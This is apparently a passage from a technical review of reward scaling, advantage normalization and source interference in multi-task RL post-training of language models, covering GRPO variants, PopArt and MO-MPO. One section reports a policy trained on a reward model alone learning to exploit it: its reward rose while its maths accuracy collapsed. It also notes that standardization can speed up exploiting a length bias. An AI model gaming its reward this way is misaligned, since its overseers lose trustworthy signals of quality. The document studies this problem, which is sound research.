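$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_u}{\sigma_{\text{task}}}, \qquad \sigma_{\text{task}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \sigma_u^2}$$

Here μ_u and σ_u are the mean and standard deviation for prompt u, and U is the set of prompts for that task in the batch. Suppose the chat source has two prompts. Quality scores are 0.2 above and below the group mean for the first, and only 0.0005 above and below it for the second. Dividing by each group's standard deviation gives advantages of ±0.87 for the first prompt and, with TRL's small constant, ±0.74 for the second. Dividing by the shared number gives ±1.22 and ±0.003, so the advantages for the near-tie stay small.

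Averaging the spread within prompts is better than pooling all of a task's scores. If one prompt's responses score about 0.9 and another's about 0.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the pooled standard deviation is 0.40. Dividing by it would make the advantages eight times too small because one prompt is easier than the other.

Lv and colleagues calculated the average absolute advantage for each of the nine tasks, then divided the standard deviation of those averages by their mean. This measure of imbalance was 0.54 without a divisor, 0.34 with ordinary GRPO and 0.18 with the shared divisor. Some imbalance is expected under GRPO because a group whose responses all get the same score has zero advantages whatever the divisor. For the 4B model, about 31% of the training problems were always solved and 11% were never solved.

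Their explanation is doubtful where it says that continuous metrics such as F1 vary more than exact match and so produce larger updates. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean μ, the variance can't exceed μ(1 − μ), and it reaches this limit only when every score is either 0 or 1. So at the same average, exact match varies at least as much as F1, and F1 can vary more only if its average is closer to 0.5. The measured imbalance between tasks is real, but the type of metric does not explain it in the direction they suggest.

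The full method, TMN-Reweight, adds a second step that strengthens positive advantages on hard prompts and weakens them on easy ones, and does the reverse for negative advantages. TMN-Reweight raised the average on long-document benchmarks from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0. One test of reasoning over many documents improved from 65.1 to 69.6, while a retrieval test fell from 67.5 to 65.5. The benefit depended on a setting that estimates difficulty by blending a prompt's own average score with its task's average. Values of 0.5 and 0.8 gave 62.9 and 63.0, but values of 0 and 1 gave 61.3 and 61.5, below GRPO. No run used the shared divisor alone, so the 0.8-point gain is weak evidence about the effect of rescaling.

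The divisor is also hard to estimate for rare tasks. Summarization and ranking each make up 0.5% of the dataset, which averages less than one prompt per batch of 128. If a batch contains only one prompt from a task, the shared divisor equals that prompt's standard deviation and the rule becomes ordinary GRPO.

### Does equal variance mean equal importance?

All these normalizations assume that sources with the same variance have the same influence. But even the typical size of an advantage can differ between sources with the same variance. After standardization, the mean absolute advantage is 1 if scores split evenly between two values and about 0.80 if they follow a bell curve. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) states a theorem that, among bounded rewards with the same average, a two-valued reward gives the largest mean absolute advantage. For a verifier that returns 0 or 1, this holds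 at a pass rate of 50% but not in general. At 10%, the mean absolute advantage is 0.60, less than for a bell curve.

Scaling rewards to unit variance gives each response similar influence, so a source with 90% of the prompts still contributes most of the update. Four of GoLongRL's nine tasks make up 92% of its dataset. AgentRL repeats examples from smaller datasets until each task appears about equally often, so its good results depend on equal sampling as well as normalization.

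Tasks with equal score variance can still have very different gradients, because a gradient also depends on whether the differences in score are related to what the policy wrote. Random scores, for example, can have any variance, but their average gradient is zero. The derivation behind GoLongRL's divisor gives an upper limit on the size of a task's gradient, so making the variances equal only makes those limits equal.

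Dividing by a group's standard deviation also hides whether its responses' scores differ a lot or hardly at all. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) deals with open-ended tasks, where the size of a score difference says something about quality. In its diagnostic run with a 7B model, leaving out the division led to faster improvement and higher peak rewards.

Putting tasks on the same scale doesn't make them progress at the same pace either. In *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran AgentRL's method on a 3B model and tracked the policy's entropy on each task. The policy quickly settled on a few actions in some tasks while it was still exploring in others. Later, its entropy on some tasks suddenly rose again. They kept the normalization but gave each task its own limit on the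 probability ratio, tighter where entropy had fallen furthest. This raised the average success rate from 51.6% to 54.3%, with gains on four tasks and a slight loss on knowledge graphs.

### Noise in a source with little left to learn

Standardization does the most damage when the policy has almost nothing left to learn from a source. Suppose the noise in a reward model's scores has a standard deviation of 0.05. The real differences in quality start with a standard deviation of 0.20 and shrink as the policy learns to write consistently good responses. A divisor fixed at the start is 0.206, the initial standard deviation of signal and noise combined.

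| Spread of real quality | Fixed divisor: signal / noise | Standardized again: signal / noise | Noise share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 0.97 / 0.24 | 6% |
| 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 0.05 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.98 | 96% |

With a fixed divisor, the updates from this source shrink as the real differences disappear, whereas repeated standardization keeps the source's total influence the same and makes the noise four times as strong. Random noise mostly makes training less efficient. But if the noise comes from a slight bias toward long responses, the policy can learn to exploit that bias, and standardization makes it learn four times as fast.

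Verifiers have the same problem. Suppose the policy answers every problem in a source correctly, but the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of the answers. The scores have a variance of 0.0099, compared with 0.25 for a source where half the answers pass, so without normalization the solved source's mean-square advantage is only 4% as large. Normalizing within each source makes the two equal. Each wrongly rejected answer then gets an advantage of about −10, and everything the policy learns from the solved source comes from the verifier's mistakes.

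### Statistics that move with the policy

Many implementations smooth the mean and standard deviation over several steps, so that a single unusual batch doesn't change the scale much. Suppose the code moves the running standard deviation 1% of the way toward the current value at each step, and the raw spread of the chat scores falls quickly from 4 to 1. The effective weight of one reward-model point is 0.25 at first, 0.48 after 100 steps and eventually 1. Style then counts four times as much relative to a correct answer, although nobody has changed a setting. If new prompts push the spread back up to 4, the chat advantages are four times too large at first, and they stay too large until the running standard deviation catches up.

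A running mean also lags behind when scores change. Tao and colleagues trained a policy with the reward model alone on hard-to-check problems, and its average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within the first 100 steps. A running mean that closes a tenth of the gap at each step would trail such a rise by more than 2 points, so ordinary responses would appear better than average. The lag matters only in runs that don't subtract the group mean.

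In that run, accuracy on a standard maths test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and almost to zero by step 150. The policy had learned to exploit the reward model. A log of batch-standardized rewards would have hidden the suspicious rise in reward, because their average is always zero. Developers who standardize therefore also need to log the raw scores and an independent measure of quality.

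Setting a minimum for the divisor prevents the worst magnification. If the code divides by the standard deviation or 0.2, whichever is larger, the source in the noise table behaves almost as it would with a fixed divisor. But this rule would also weaken a source the policy has barely begun to learn. A pass rate of 1% produces the same standard deviation as a pass rate of 99%, yet the rare successes at 1% are the most useful examples in the batch. With a verifier, the pass rate distinguishes these two cases. A reward model's scores have no known maximum, so a narrow spread could mean that the responses are all excellent or all equally poor.

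## Evidence that a mixed run favours one source

In a mixed run, a model may learn more from one source than another even when all scores are on the same scale. Several studies have compared sources within a mixed run or compared the run with training on each source alone. Whether they find a bias, and toward which source, depends partly on what they measure.

### How to measure bias toward a source

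The most direct measure is a source's share of the gradient. Let g_d be the average gradient from source d and λ_d the source's share of the batch. The policy moves along the sum g = Σ λ_d g_d, and source d contributes

$$\text{share}_d = \frac{\lambda_d\,\langle g_d,\, g\rangle}{\lVert g\rVert^2}$$

The brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two gradients point in similar directions, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when they conflict. The sources' shares add to 1. If two equally sampled sources have orthogonal gradients with squared lengths of 15 and 1, their shares are 94% and 6%.

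A small step of size η along g changes the expected reward on source e by about

$$\Delta J_e \approx \eta\Big(\lambda_e \lVert g_e\rVert^2 + \sum_{d \ne e} \lambda_d\,\langle g_e,\, g_d\rangle\Big)$$

*RM-OPD* (2026), which trains language models as judges, uses an expansion of this kind to explain why mixed training left gaps relative to training on each domain alone. According to the expansion, learning on a source can be slow because its own gradient is small or because the gradients of other sources point against it.

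Another measure is reward gain, the rise in a source's average training reward over recent steps. *PAC* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) estimates it by fitting a straight line to each source's mean reward over a recent window and taking the slope. This measures learning more directly than gradients do, but it depends on the reward's units and on the room left for improvement. If the policy already succeeds 95% of the time on a source, its success rate there can rise by at most five percentage points.

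Held-out tests avoid part of this problem by using a single-source run as the yardstick. The share of the gain that the mixed run retains is

$$\text{retention} = \frac{\text{mixed} - \text{untrained}}{\text{single-source} - \text{untrained}}$$

If training on chat alone raises a test score from 40 to 60 and the mixed run reaches 55, retention is 75%, because the mixed run keeps 15 of the 20 points gained. This figure depends on the training budget. If both runs process the same total number of responses, a run split equally between two sources trains on only half as many chat responses as the chat-only run, so it may score lower even if the sources don't interfere with each other. An average over sources can also hide a source from which the model has learned nothing, which is why *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) tracks accuracy on the worst task.

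### Unequal gradients under equal sampling

In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) provide the most detailed measurements of gradient size. They used GRPO to train instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on two mixtures. One mixture combined programming, competition maths (MATH), questions about financial tables and text (FinQA), and Countdown, where the policy combines given numbers to reach a target. The other contained only maths, with problems from basic arithmetic, MATH and the harder DeepScaleR.

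Each prompt was equally likely to come from any task, so dataset size did not affect the mix of tasks. All tasks also used the same scoring rule, which gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for a malformed response.

Measuring a gradient's length takes some care, because sampling noise makes it look longer. For a batch of B samples, the measured gradient ĝ has an expected squared length of

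$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g\rVert^2 = \lVert g\rVert^2 + \frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)}{B}$$

where Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the individual samples' gradients. A task with noisy gradients could therefore appear to dominate without pushing the policy consistently in any direction. Wu and colleagues split each batch into halves and took the inner product of their gradients, which removes the extra term on average because the noise in the two halves is independent. To save computation they used only the last attention block of the network. A check on the 3B Qwen model found the same ranking of tasks in the first and middle blocks.

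On the 7B model, programming had the largest gradients throughout training, with a squared length up to 15 times that of MATH. In the maths mixture, the squared length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the others. Since √33 is about 5.7, arithmetic in effect trained with a learning rate up to 5.7 times as high as the others'. The other two models showed the same kind of imbalance.

Larger gradients did not bring larger reward gains. Wu and colleagues measured the gain at three points in training by subtracting the average reward in a window before each point from the average in the window after it. Programming, which the run favoured by share of the gradient, had one of the lowest gains in its mixture, and arithmetic had the lowest in the second half of training.

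Two tasks can be equally far from their best achievable reward and still have gradients of very different sizes. Suppose the distance from the best achievable reward on a task is ½ax², where x is a parameter and a is the curvature. The squared gradient is then 2a times that distance, so if one task has 33 times the curvature of another at the same distance, its squared gradient is 33 times as large. A shrinking gradient within one task is a sign that little remains to be learned, but comparing gradients between tasks doesn't show which has more left to learn unless their curvatures are taken into account.

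The team also tested whether large gradients are a useful guide for allocating training time. They sampled each task with a probability that rose with its gradient length, subject to a minimum of 10%, instead of sampling all tasks equally. The table gives average test accuracy.

| Model | Four tasks: equal sampling | Four tasks: by gradient | Maths: equal sampling | Maths: by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
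| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons. On the four-task mixture, the Qwen models lost most on Countdown, where the smaller model's score dropped from 50.0 to 42.5 and the larger model's from 59.0 to 53.0. These differences may be partly due to chance. In one variant the sampling probabilities were nearly equal, so the scores should hardly have changed, yet the Llama model's average was 2.9 points lower. Wu and colleagues conclude only that gradient size is an unreliable guide, not that it points the wrong way.

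The measurements are stronger evidence of an imbalance than of harm. The study did not equalize the gradients in any run or compare the mixed run with training on each task alone, so how much training on programming reduced performance on MATH remains unknown.

### Why rescaling rewards may not close the gap

Wu and colleagues found that differences in advantage did not explain why some tasks produced larger gradients than others. The advantage multiplies the gradient of each response, and within each task the gradient grew with the average absolute advantage. But at the same absolute advantage, MATH produced much smaller gradients than FinQA. Accuracy, response length and prompt length didn't account for the differences either. FinQA has long prompts, averaging 1,162 tokens, and large gradients, but arithmetic has the largest gradients in its mixture and the shortest prompts, at 105 tokens.

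In Bay and Yearick's formula from the discussion of normalization, the rewards determine only the factor σ. The rest of the difference can come from the text of the responses, which determines how far apart the average gradient directions of correct and incorrect responses are. This depends on how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters, and on whether the correct responses to a prompt have something in common that the incorrect ones lack.

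In these runs, all tasks shared one reward function and GRPO standardized the rewards within every group. That is most of what calibration is supposed to provide, yet the gradients remained unequal. A developer could still equalize them by multiplying all of a source's advantages by a constant, which also scales its gradient. The constant would have to come from measured gradients, because it cannot be determined from reward statistics.

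Choosing which source to sample by advantage can also favour one source for too long. Yu, Zheng and colleagues mixed maths, programming and logic puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie. When their scheduler allocated prompts by absolute advantage alone, it kept sampling the puzzles after their rewards had levelled off. Also using the slope of the reward raised a 7B model's average test score by 9.5%.

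### Maths and chat in equal halves

Yin and colleagues ran the experiment closest to this reference's running example. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 60 steps on 5,000 prompts, which were all maths problems, all chat requests or half of each. In one mixed run, they scored both halves with the reward model. In another, they scored the maths half with a verifier and divided the reward model's chat scores by 20.

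MATH500 and AIME are maths tests. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a judge model to compare the policy's answers to open-ended requests with a GPT-4 model's answers, and the AlpacaEval score is corrected for length.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths only, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
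| Mixed, verifier and reward model | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mixed, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Maths with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat, then maths with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

The mixed run scored 2.4 points higher on MATH500 and 7.5 points lower on AlpacaEval when the verifier scored the maths half than when the reward model scored both halves. The Arena-Hard score hardly changed. Yin and colleagues conclude that the verifier helps a little on competition maths but somewhat worsens performance on AlpacaEval.

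The maths part of this conclusion is weakly supported. The team repeated only one configuration, the mixture with the reward model on both halves, and the repeat run scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME. Against that run, the verifier's advantage shrinks to 0.4 points on MATH500 and disappears on AIME. The AlpacaEval gap is more robust, since the repeat run scored 52.5, still six points above the mixture with the verifier.

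A run from the same paper suggests that the mixed run scored 46.5 on AlpacaEval, against 61.2 for chat alone, because it trained on less chat, not because the verified maths problems interfered. The mixed run processed about 30,700 chat responses, half of its total. A chat-only run with 3,000 prompts and 30 steps processed the same number and scored 46.4. Adding verified maths to that amount of chat therefore made no visible difference to the score, whereas adding maths scored by the reward model raised it by 7.6 points. On this comparison, the drawback of using the verifier is a missed opportunity to teach style on maths prompts.

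Single AlpacaEval scores are weak evidence for any such account because they can change quickly. The full chat-only run's score rose from 45.1 to 61.2 in the last third of training, so a different stopping point would have produced different gaps.

The paper doesn't vary the divisor of 20, and the choice of divisor matters more here than it would under GRPO. The method subtracts the value model's predicted reward without dividing by each source's spread, so a divisor of 10 would have doubled the chat advantages relative to the maths ones. The two mixed runs differ in the divisor as well as the maths scorer, because the run with the reward model on both halves needed no divisor. Part of the 7.5-point gap could come from the weight the divisor gave to chat. Runs with divisors of 5, 10, 20 and 40 would show how large that part is.

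### One source after the other

Training on the sources in sequence avoids combining their scores in one update, but the sources still compete. The sequential runs by Yin and colleagues used 5,000 prompts in each stage, so they trained for twice as long as the mixed runs. Training on maths after chat lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2, and training on chat after maths brought it to only 48.8. When the second stage used questions from many academic fields instead of maths, the score fell only to 60.4. Arena-Hard stayed near or above its chat-only level in every order. The highest MATH500 score, 83.2, came from maths followed by chat, but each order had only one run.

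Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, describe how a policy can forget the first domain it trains on while learning the second, and how training on the first can limit what it later learns from the second. They link this limitation to entropy, which usually fell during maths training and rose during chat training. A policy that trains on maths first has already settled on fewer ways of answering when the chat stage starts.

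The better order depended on the model. On Qwen2.5-7B, chat followed by maths gave a slightly higher chat average than the reverse (41.0 against 38.3). On Llama-3.1-8B, the same order reduced the chat average to −0.1, compared with 31.0 for maths followed by chat. (One of the three chat tests allows negative scores.)

### Further comparisons with single-source runs

Cai and colleagues also mixed maths and chat in every batch, with a correctness check for maths and a reward model for chat. On Qwen2.5-7B, the mixed run averaged 58.9 on maths and 38.0 on chat. The differences that the paper reports for its sequential runs imply scores of about 61.7 for training on maths alone and 47.9 for training on chat alone. Mixing therefore lowered the chat score by roughly ten points and the maths score by three, although GRPO had standardized the advantages for every prompt. A shortage of examples can't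 explain these losses, because the mixed run made two passes over both datasets, and each single-domain run made two passes over its own. Even a mixture with 90% maths scored lower on maths than training on maths alone.

Normalizing advantages separately for each source, as AgentRL does, raised the chat average from 38.0 to 42.5 and left maths at 58.8. The whole improvement came from AlpacaEval, which rose from 26.2 to 44.8, while the two other chat tests fell by 3.3 and 1.7 points. Normalizing this way may therefore help the weaker source, but the evidence is weak because it depends on one volatile test.

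*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a smaller loss from mixing, again in chat. Training alternated between batches of maths and batches of chat. The maths score came close to that of a maths-only run, and the chat scores were a bit lower than those of a chat-only run. A starting model solved each of the maths problems between 20% and 80% of the time, so most groups probably contained both right and wrong answers.

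Large gaps between sources also appear when every source has a verifier, so chat's losses do not mean that sources with verifiers always do better. Yu, Zheng and colleagues compared training on a uniform mix of maths, programming and logic puzzles with training on each alone, averaging three runs in each case.

| Model and training | Maths | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mixed | 45.0 | 21.7 | 64.0 |
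| Qwen2.5-7B, separate | 51.4 | 25.0 | 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mixed | 49.7 | 24.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, separate | 65.0 | 28.0 | 99.4 |

The 7B model lost most on logic and the 32B model lost most on maths, so the same mixture can disadvantage different sources. Each separate run spent its whole budget on one domain, which probably explains part of every gap. Oddly, after mixed training, the 32B model scored 64.8 on MATH500, below the 7B model's 72.7.

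Sources can compete even when they are very similar. In *ReCal*, Yu, Tong and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to decide which of several language models to consult, using 7,000 questions from each of two collections of factual questions. Between steps 60 and 75, an earlier method improved on one collection while getting worse on the other. *ReCal* improved on both throughout training. Its method includes normalization within each dataset and extra weight for prompts whose rewards varied widely. Removing both parts lowered the average score over seven test sets from 0.481 to 0.456. Because they were removed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the dataset normalization contributed.

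### The case that tasks hardly interfere

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B separately on maths, science, logic and programming, and compared how each task changed its parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the changes for different tasks had a cosine similarity of around 0.1 or more. After GRPO, the similarity was about 0.00001, so the changes were practically orthogonal. The GRPO changes were also far smaller, with an average length of 0.03 compared with 7.4 for supervised fine-tuning.

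Their theoretical argument starts from the fact that GRPO advantages sum to zero within a group. Any gradient direction that all responses to a prompt share therefore cancels, and only the differences between responses remain. If V_i² bounds the average squared size of those differences on task i, the interference between two tasks obeys

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}\,\langle g_i,\, g_j\rangle\,\big| \le V_i\,V_j$$

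The differences are small because the same policy wrote all the responses to the same prompt.

This bound is weaker evidence than the measured similarities. By the same steps, a task's own squared gradient can't exceed V_i², so a small V limits useful learning as much as it limits interference. The ratio of interference to useful learning is what matters in a mixed run, and the bound doesn't constrain it.

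Tasks whose parameter updates are nearly orthogonal can evidently still strongly affect each other's results. Training on maths raised the science score from 34.9 to 42.5, a gain more than half as large as the one from training on science.

In full-parameter training, mixing reduced gains only slightly. On the 1.5B model, the mixed run gained an average of 8.9 points over the untrained model, against 9.3 for separate runs. On a 7B model, the gains were 5.6 and 6.5, and the largest shortfall was 2.4 points, on programming. Mixing did worse in an earlier comparison that trained only a small set of added parameters. The science score was 43.2 after the mixed run and 48.5 after a separate run. The programming gain was only a quarter as large in the mixed run, although the separate run had gained just 2.8 points.

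### Do the findings conflict?

The results on gradient size and on interference are compatible, because gradients can be orthogonal and still differ in length. Zhu and colleagues mention the imbalance in length that Wu and colleagues found as a possible reason why mixed training gained less than training in stages.

Even when two sources have orthogonal gradients, the stronger one can slow the weaker one's progress if the update size is limited. Suppose two equally sampled sources have orthogonal gradients with squared lengths of 15 and 1. With a fixed learning rate and no limit on the update, the weaker source's first-order progress doesn't depend on the stronger one. But training code often shortens updates that exceed a maximum length, as Wu and colleagues' code does. The combined squared length is 16, so the component of a shortened step along the weaker source's gradient is 1/√16, or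 a quarter, of the step's length. If the gradients were equally long, it would be 0.71. Lowering the learning rate to keep the stronger source stable also slows the weaker one.

The disagreement with Cai and colleagues is harder to resolve. They report that maths and chat gradients often conflict when training Llama-3.1-8B, where a conflict is any negative inner product, however small. A similarity that fluctuates around zero is negative about half the time, so frequent conflicts alone are consistent with nearly orthogonal gradients. However, the ten-point loss on chat is much larger than the losses in the full-parameter runs of Zhu and colleagues.

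The choice of tasks is a plausible reason for the low interference. Maths, science, logic and programming all reward a correct answer reached by careful reasoning, and in Zhu and colleagues' experiments, progress on one usually helped the others. Chat rewards a different way of writing, and its entropy moved in the opposite direction from that of maths. The evidence for low interference comes only from sources with checkable answers, so it does not cover the mixture in which partially scored examples usually occur.

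### An experiment on the missing score itself

No published experiment appears to change only the rule for missing scores in a mixed run. The studies above change the prompts, the scorer, the sampling or the order of training. In the mixtures used by Yin and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, each response received a single score from the scorer for its source. No response had both a correctness score and a quality score, so no sum had a missing term.

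A suitable experiment would follow the running example, scoring maths responses on correctness and quality and chat responses only on quality. All runs would share the same starting model, prompts, prompt order and weights. Each would handle the missing correctness score on chat responses differently, by filling in zero, filling in the observed average, or dividing by the available weight.

The experiment would need to test these rules with several baselines, because the effect should depend on the baseline. With a group mean and no division, the fills cancel, so any difference between those two runs is due to chance. With a batch mean or a value model, the experiment would show whether the extra noise from a zero fill affects the final policy.

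In a second part, the experimenter would hide known scores. The experimenter could withhold correctness scores for 10% of the maths responses, once at random and once mainly for long responses, then compare a zero fill, a neutral fill and removal from the group with a run that uses every score. Withholding the answer keys for half the maths problems would test majority votes in the same way, this time with a quality score present. Because the true scores are known, the experimenter could measure how far each rule moves the advantages from their correct values and how it affects the policy.

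Each mixed run would need to be compared with a run on each source alone, using the same number of responses from that source as the mixed run. Otherwise, the effect of having less data from a source could be mistaken for interference. The experimenter would also have to tune the learning rate separately for each rule, since some rules change the size of all advantages. Besides test scores, the logs should contain each source's share of the gradient, its raw rewards and the length of its responses.

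The number of repetitions matters as much as the design. Yin and colleagues made two runs with the same settings, and the results imply a standard deviation of about 1.4 points on MATH500, though two runs give only a rough estimate. With that much noise, each rule needs about eight runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of two points. One of their runs took around three hours on a machine with eight GPUs, so the 24 runs needed to compare three rules under one baseline at that scale would take about 72 hours on such a machine.

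## Methods from multi-objective and multi-task learning

Researchers dealt with competing rewards in robots and video games long before they did so in language models. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, one action earns several scores, such as correctness and quality for a maths response. In multi-task reinforcement learning, one policy learns several tasks with separate rewards, such as maths and chat. Training on partially scored examples combines the two settings.

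### Vector rewards and Pareto-optimal policies

*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard formulation, in which every action receives a vector of rewards with one entry per objective. A policy therefore has one expected return for each objective. It dominates another policy if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the set of all such policies is the Pareto front.

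Choosing a policy from the front requires a preference between the objectives, which developers usually express as a weighted sum. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), an overview of GRPO-based methods, notes that these weights need manual tuning and that the components may still push the policy in conflicting directions.

The weights are hard to choose because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards. Abdolmaleki and colleagues showed this with an example that has one state and three actions, where going left earns 1 on the first objective and 4 on the second. Rewards of (3, 3) for going up and (4, 1) for going right reproduce the choices they report. The table shows the weighted sums before and after multiplying the first objective by 20.

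| Weights | Left, up, right | Choice | Left, up, right after rescaling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 2.5, 3.0, 2.5 | Up | 12.0, 31.5, 40.5 | Right |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.3, 3.0, 3.7 | Right | 18.4, 54.3, 72.1 | Right |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 3.7, 3.0, 1.3 | Left | 5.6, 8.7, 8.9 | Right |

After the rescaling, even a ninefold preference for the second objective leads to the action that is worst for it.

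### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Suppose going up earned (2, 2) instead of (3, 3). Up would still be Pareto-optimal among the three actions, since left and right are each worse on one objective, but no weights would give it the highest score. With weights w and 1 − w, up scores 2, while the better of the other two always scores at least 2.5.

How much this matters depends on whether good average scores are enough. A policy that goes left and right equally often averages 2.5 on each objective, which beats going up. But if the objectives are thoroughness and brevity, alternating between exhaustive and terse answers is worse than giving answers of medium length. Some policies also can't mix actions freely. Abdolmaleki and colleagues point out that robot controllers usually output a single action or a bell curve centered on one, which limits how well they can balance the objectives.

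Taking the lower of the two scores instead of their sum would select up, because its lower score is 2 and the alternative's is 1. This rule also needs the scores to be in comparable units, and it handles missing scores badly. If the code replaced a chat response's missing correctness score with zero, the lower score would be zero for every response with a nonnegative quality score, and the policy would learn nothing about quality.

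A method can miss part of the front for reasons other than such a blind spot. In Deep Sea Treasure, a grid world where more valuable treasures take longer to reach, Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried 101 evenly spaced weightings and found policies for eight of the ten points on the front. They expect they would have found all ten with better-chosen weights.

### When entries of the vector are missing

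The classical setting assumes that every objective has a reward at every step and that the agent observes it. An unobserved correctness score violates the assumption that the agent observes every reward, which the monitored decision processes described earlier relax. If a score is inapplicable, part of the reward vector doesn't exist, which violates the assumption that every objective has a reward.

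Pareto optimality still makes sense if each objective is an average over the prompts to which it applies. Let J_c be the average correctness on maths, J_q the average quality over all prompts, and λ the share of maths prompts. If the code drops the missing correctness terms, the expected total is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \lambda\, w_c\, J_c + w_q\, J_q$$

The share of maths prompts therefore acts as part of the weight on correctness. With both nominal weights at 1, cutting maths from half of the prompts to a tenth reduces the effective weight on average correctness from 0.5 to 0.1, while the weight on quality stays at 1. A developer who adds chat data therefore changes the relative weight of the objectives, even if the nominal weights stay the same.

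### PopArt: rescaling what the value model predicts

In multi-task game playing, score scales differ so much that fixed weights are impractical. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the average return exceeded 2,500 in one Atari game but never rose above 15 in another. These averages also changed by orders of magnitude as the agent improved.

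PopArt, which *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) introduced, rescales the returns that the value model learns to predict. The multi-task version keeps a running mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i of the returns for each task i. The value model has a separate output n_i for each task, and its prediction in the original units is σ_i n_i + μ_i. The advantage is

$$A = \frac{G - \mu_i}{\sigma_i} - n_i(s) = \frac{G - v_i(s)}{\sigma_i}$$

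where G is the observed return and v_i the prediction in original units. The policy itself doesn't receive the task label, so it has to recognize the game from the screen.

A change in μ or σ would alter every prediction, so PopArt adjusts the last layer of the value model to compensate. Suppose the normalized output for a state is 2 when μ is 0 and σ is 5, so the predicted return is 10. If new data raise μ to 6 and σ to 8, the same output would give a predicted return of 22. PopArt changes the layer's weights so that the output becomes 0.5, which keeps the predicted return at 10. The name is short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

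Hessel and colleagues trained one agent on 57 Atari games and measured its median score on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human player scores 100%. Many earlier agents clipped large rewards. Clipping reduces differences in reward size, but the agent learns to collect frequent rewards instead of valuable ones.

| Agent | Atari, clipped rewards | Atari, original rewards | DeepMind Lab, 30 tasks |
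|---|---|---|---|
| Without PopArt | 59.7% | 0.3% | 58.4% |
| With PopArt | 110.7% | 107.0% | 72.8% |

On Atari, giving the value model separate outputs for each game without the rescaling did slightly worse than the ordinary agent, so the gain came from the rescaling.

AgentRL normalizes advantages within each task with the same aim for language-model agents. The part of PopArt that preserves predictions applies only to runs with a value model, which GRPO lacks. In a run like Yin and colleagues', with 512 responses from each source per step, PopArt's published update rate would move each source's statistics about 14% of the way toward their current values at every step. As with any pooled spread, differences between easy and hard prompts would enlarge PopArt's divisor and shrink a source's advantages.

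### MO-MPO: preferences without units

Abdolmaleki and colleagues addressed the scale problem by replacing the weights with limits on how far each objective may change the policy. Their method, MO-MPO (multi-objective maximum a posteriori policy optimization), learns a separate estimate Q_k of the long-run value of each action for each objective k. It then computes an improved policy for that objective alone:

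$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(Q_k(s,a)/\eta_k\big)$$

The temperature η_k determines how strongly q_k favours high-value actions. MO-MPO sets it to keep the average KL divergence between q_k and the old policy, a measure of how much they differ, within a budget ε_k. Finally, the new policy is trained to imitate all the improved policies at once. Multiplying an objective's rewards by 20 also multiplies the temperature by 20, so q_k stays the same. In the three-action example, MO-MPO's choices were the same before and after the rescaling.

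For small budgets, a short calculation connects this method to the normalization of advantages. The KL divergence is then approximately the variance of Q_k divided by 2η_k², so the temperature is

$$\eta_k \approx \frac{s_k}{\sqrt{2\varepsilon_k}}$$

where s_k² is the variance of Q_k among the policy's actions in one state, averaged over states. The update adds up the centred values, each divided by s_k and multiplied by √(2ε_k). It therefore resembles GDPO with weights of √(2ε_k), except that all prompts share a divisor, as in GoLongRL. Budgets of 0.01 and 0.002, which Abdolmaleki and colleagues used to favour one objective, correspond to a weight ratio of √5, or about 2.2.

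If half the prompts have no correctness score and the code fills in a constant, those prompts have zero variance. By the same calculation, the average variance then halves, the temperature falls by a factor of √2, and correctness counts √2 times as much on maths. Averaging only over prompts with the score avoids this. As with other methods that divide by the spread, an objective whose scores contain only noise still uses its whole budget in MO-MPO.

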